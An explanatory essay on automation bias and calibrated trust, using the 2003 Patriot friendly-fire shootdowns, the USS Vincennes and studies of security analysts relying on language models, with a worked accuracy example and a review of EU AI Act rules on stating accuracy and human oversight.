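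A supervisor who doesn't know how accurate the aid is could still hold a screener accountable for what she controls, such as whether she looks at unflagged bags and searches flagged ones. Airports already project fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags, and her responses to these would show whether she looks at the unflagged bags. The people who tested the aid and decided what to tell her about it are responsible for whether its output was reliable enough for her to trust.

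## Patriot crews in 2003 and cybersecurity analysts today

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army tests had shown that the Patriot air-defense system sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, but the Army did not teach this to Patriot crews. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes what the Army Research Laboratory found when a general asked how this could have happened. Several official inquiries cover the shootdowns.

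Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object from its flight path and other signs, including whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" query. Operators see the result as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes resemble the consent and veto conditions in the experiment with four simulated drones.

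### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query, got no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

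The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The most likely reason the Tornado did not reply was a power failure in its transponder, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shootdown. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

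A missing transponder reply was weak evidence of an enemy in any case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. If transponders had failed to answer on one sortie in a hundred, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, and about 98% of silent tracks would have been friendly. Nearly all the evidence for a missile therefore had to come from the flight path, which the computer judged by loose criteria.

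The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. They might have had time to ask a neighboring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than specific Iraqi threats or false alarms.

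Nobody else was well placed to stop the crew from firing, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

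### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look.

The second shootdown came ten days later, on April 2, near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the track was a missile.

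Agreement between Patriot radars was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks of ballistic missiles. Suppose a missile track is 100 times as likely to appear when there is a missile as when there is only an aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, so after one report the odds are still 40 to 1 against a missile. A second report would make the odds 2.5 to 1 in favor if it were independent, but would leave them unchanged if it had the same cause as the first.

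Accounts of the final step differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge there, the tactical director, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, knowing the system's accuracy would not have prevented this launch, because the director misunderstood what his order would do.

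Someone could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers that recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What better judgment could have cured

Better judgment by the crew could not have repaired the Tornado's transponder, supplied the missing communications equipment or changed the computer's criteria. Ding concludes that even crews with more experience could hardly have reduced the risk, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the system. That seems too strong for the Tornado, since the inquiry thought a delay in firing would probably have saved it. But to wait, the crew would have had to go against their training and risk their lives on the symbol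 being wrong.

Hawley's 2007 report describes automation bias among Patriot operators but traces it to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. The Army's culture had encouraged crews to trust the system without question, and its training emphasized rote drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened.

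It isn't clear how much the crews knew about the problem. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army let Patriot's users go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Ding writes, however, that operators and pilots knew about most of its flaws in telling friend from foe. Pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

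The figure the Army gave its crews would have mattered. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds nearly perfect. But two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The 18% combines two kinds of supposed target. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but the Army also had its earlier test results.

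A blanket warning against trusting Patriot would have been dangerous too. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

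The Army has since accepted that the system is not always right, and trainees learn to question its classifications. But according to Hawley's 2017 account, training is not much longer than before, and similar incidents still occur in tests when crews face situations they have not trained for.

Ding's account of the USS *Vincennes* shows that apparent underreliance can also have causes other than poor judgment. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew reported it as descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings to find out. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about that number were not rejecting good advice about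 the airliner, because they received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

### Analysts and language models

Companies and governments monitor their networks from security operations centers, where analysts sort through many alerts about possible attacks. Like a screener at a checkpoint, an analyst may never learn about a threat that she and the software both missed. Some analysts now ask a language model for help.

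*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025), an exploratory study, compared two groups making security decisions, one with a language model and one without. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), people with the model were better at spotting phishing (fraudulent messages meant to get passwords or money) and at ranking passwords by strength, and they rated security policies more consistently. On harder tasks, such as choosing defenses against attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, they sometimes followed wrong suggestions, and their answers were less reliable.

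One would expect this pattern from people who don't know where the model is weak. An analyst has most reason to defer on the questions she finds hardest, and if the model is also weak on those questions, she defers most when its advice is worst. But an exploratory comparison of two groups is too little evidence to estimate how often analysts follow wrong advice.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* also cites research showing that when people all receive the same AI advice, their reasoning becomes more alike and their combined decisions become less accurate. Two analysts who ask the same model about an alert are in a similar position to the two Patriot batteries, because their agreement may only mean that they share a source of error.

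In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a language model helped people dismiss false alarms when checking for phishing, so more of the messages they flagged were real threats. When they checked for network intrusions, it helped them miss fewer attacks. On both tasks, people accepted its suggestions more readily when it seemed confident, whether or not it was right. A language model's confident wording doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, unlike the stated confidence in Spain and Bliss's radar study, where 75% meant that a target was present 75% of the time.

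Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how reliance develops over a series of alerts. Participants with technical experience, not all of them professional analysts, sorted simulated alerts with an AI system that suggested how serious each one was. They were not told whether the system was reliable. Some participants checked its advice less and less before accepting it. Others, who had received misleading advice early on, kept checking and overruling the system even after its advice improved.

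Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experience can lock people into trust or distrust. But they also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behavior. The two groups therefore received the same advice and could differ only in what they noticed or how they interpreted it. People who caught an early error may have been more careful to begin with, and would have checked more throughout anyway. The paper doesn't say how many people took part.

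Its findings on wording agree with those of *Bridging Expertise Gaps*. Participants were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, even if they had been skeptical before. Frequent high-confidence recommendations also sped up the shift toward automatic acceptance.

Analysts may avoid some of this risk by asking for evidence and context instead of a verdict. The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, followed analysts at the security company eSentire who used ChatGPT-4 over ten months. They preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions. A verdict on whether a suspicious command is malicious gives an analyst little to check. If she asks what the command does, she can often check the explanation against the command itself, so she depends less on knowing how often the model is right.

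Users' own reports are a poor substitute for measured accuracy. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a survey of 153 people who do reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. Of these, 68% said language models were sometimes or often beneficial, but their answers could not take into account errors they had accepted without noticing.

### Why one figure is not enough

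Even a conventional program's accuracy may vary. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. A government report, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database's archive, attributed the failure to a software fault that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. A test soon after startup would have shown higher accuracy than one many hours later.

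With a language model, the task makes a large difference. Suppose that nine in ten of an analyst's questions are routine, each has two possible answers, and she and the model have these accuracies:

| | Routine questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Language model | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

An analyst who knows only the overall figures should always follow the model when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, this is correct for routine questions, where the model is right in 77% of disagreements, but on hard questions it is right in only 39%, so she should keep her own answer. The model's overall accuracy also depends on which questions an analyst gives it. If a senior analyst handles routine questions herself, so that seven in ten of those she takes to the model are hard, it will be right only 70.5% of the time.

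The wording of a question can also change the model's answer. An analyst who asks whether a file is dangerous may get a different answer than one who asks for reasons to think the same file is harmless. The model may even answer the same question differently when someone repeats it. Testers therefore have to try several wordings and repeat each one. They also need a rule for scoring long answers, since a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason or mix good advice with an invented detail.

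A measured accuracy figure also applies only to the version tested. In EURECOM's survey, 86% of respondents mainly used GPT-based models, which include many versions that differ widely in ability. A supplier can replace the model behind a familiar product overnight, and the experiment on unannounced losses of reliability found that users are slow to notice a small decline. Attackers can also change their methods to exploit a model's weaknesses, which lowers its accuracy even if the model doesn't change.

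A security team could still measure a model's accuracy by testing it on the team's past alerts, where the outcomes are already known. The team could report hits, misses and false alarms separately for phishing, intrusions and other tasks, which would give analysts a short table instead of a single percentage. It would need to label the results with a date and version number, and repeat the test after every update.

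### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires the supplier's instructions to state the level of accuracy that an organization using the system can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This suits a language model better than a single percentage would, because the supplier has to describe where accuracy may drop.

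Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It has no equivalent requirement about the tendency to reject good advice.

These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as lie detectors for the police, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

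The Act would not have covered Patriot even if a European army had been using it, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Many tools in security operations centers probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

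Where the rules do apply, the accuracy figure goes to the deployer, which may be a hospital or a police force. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not explicitly require it to give them the figure. A manager could file the instructions and send staff to a course on automation bias that never mentions how often their own system is wrong, leaving them unable to judge whether they trust it too much.
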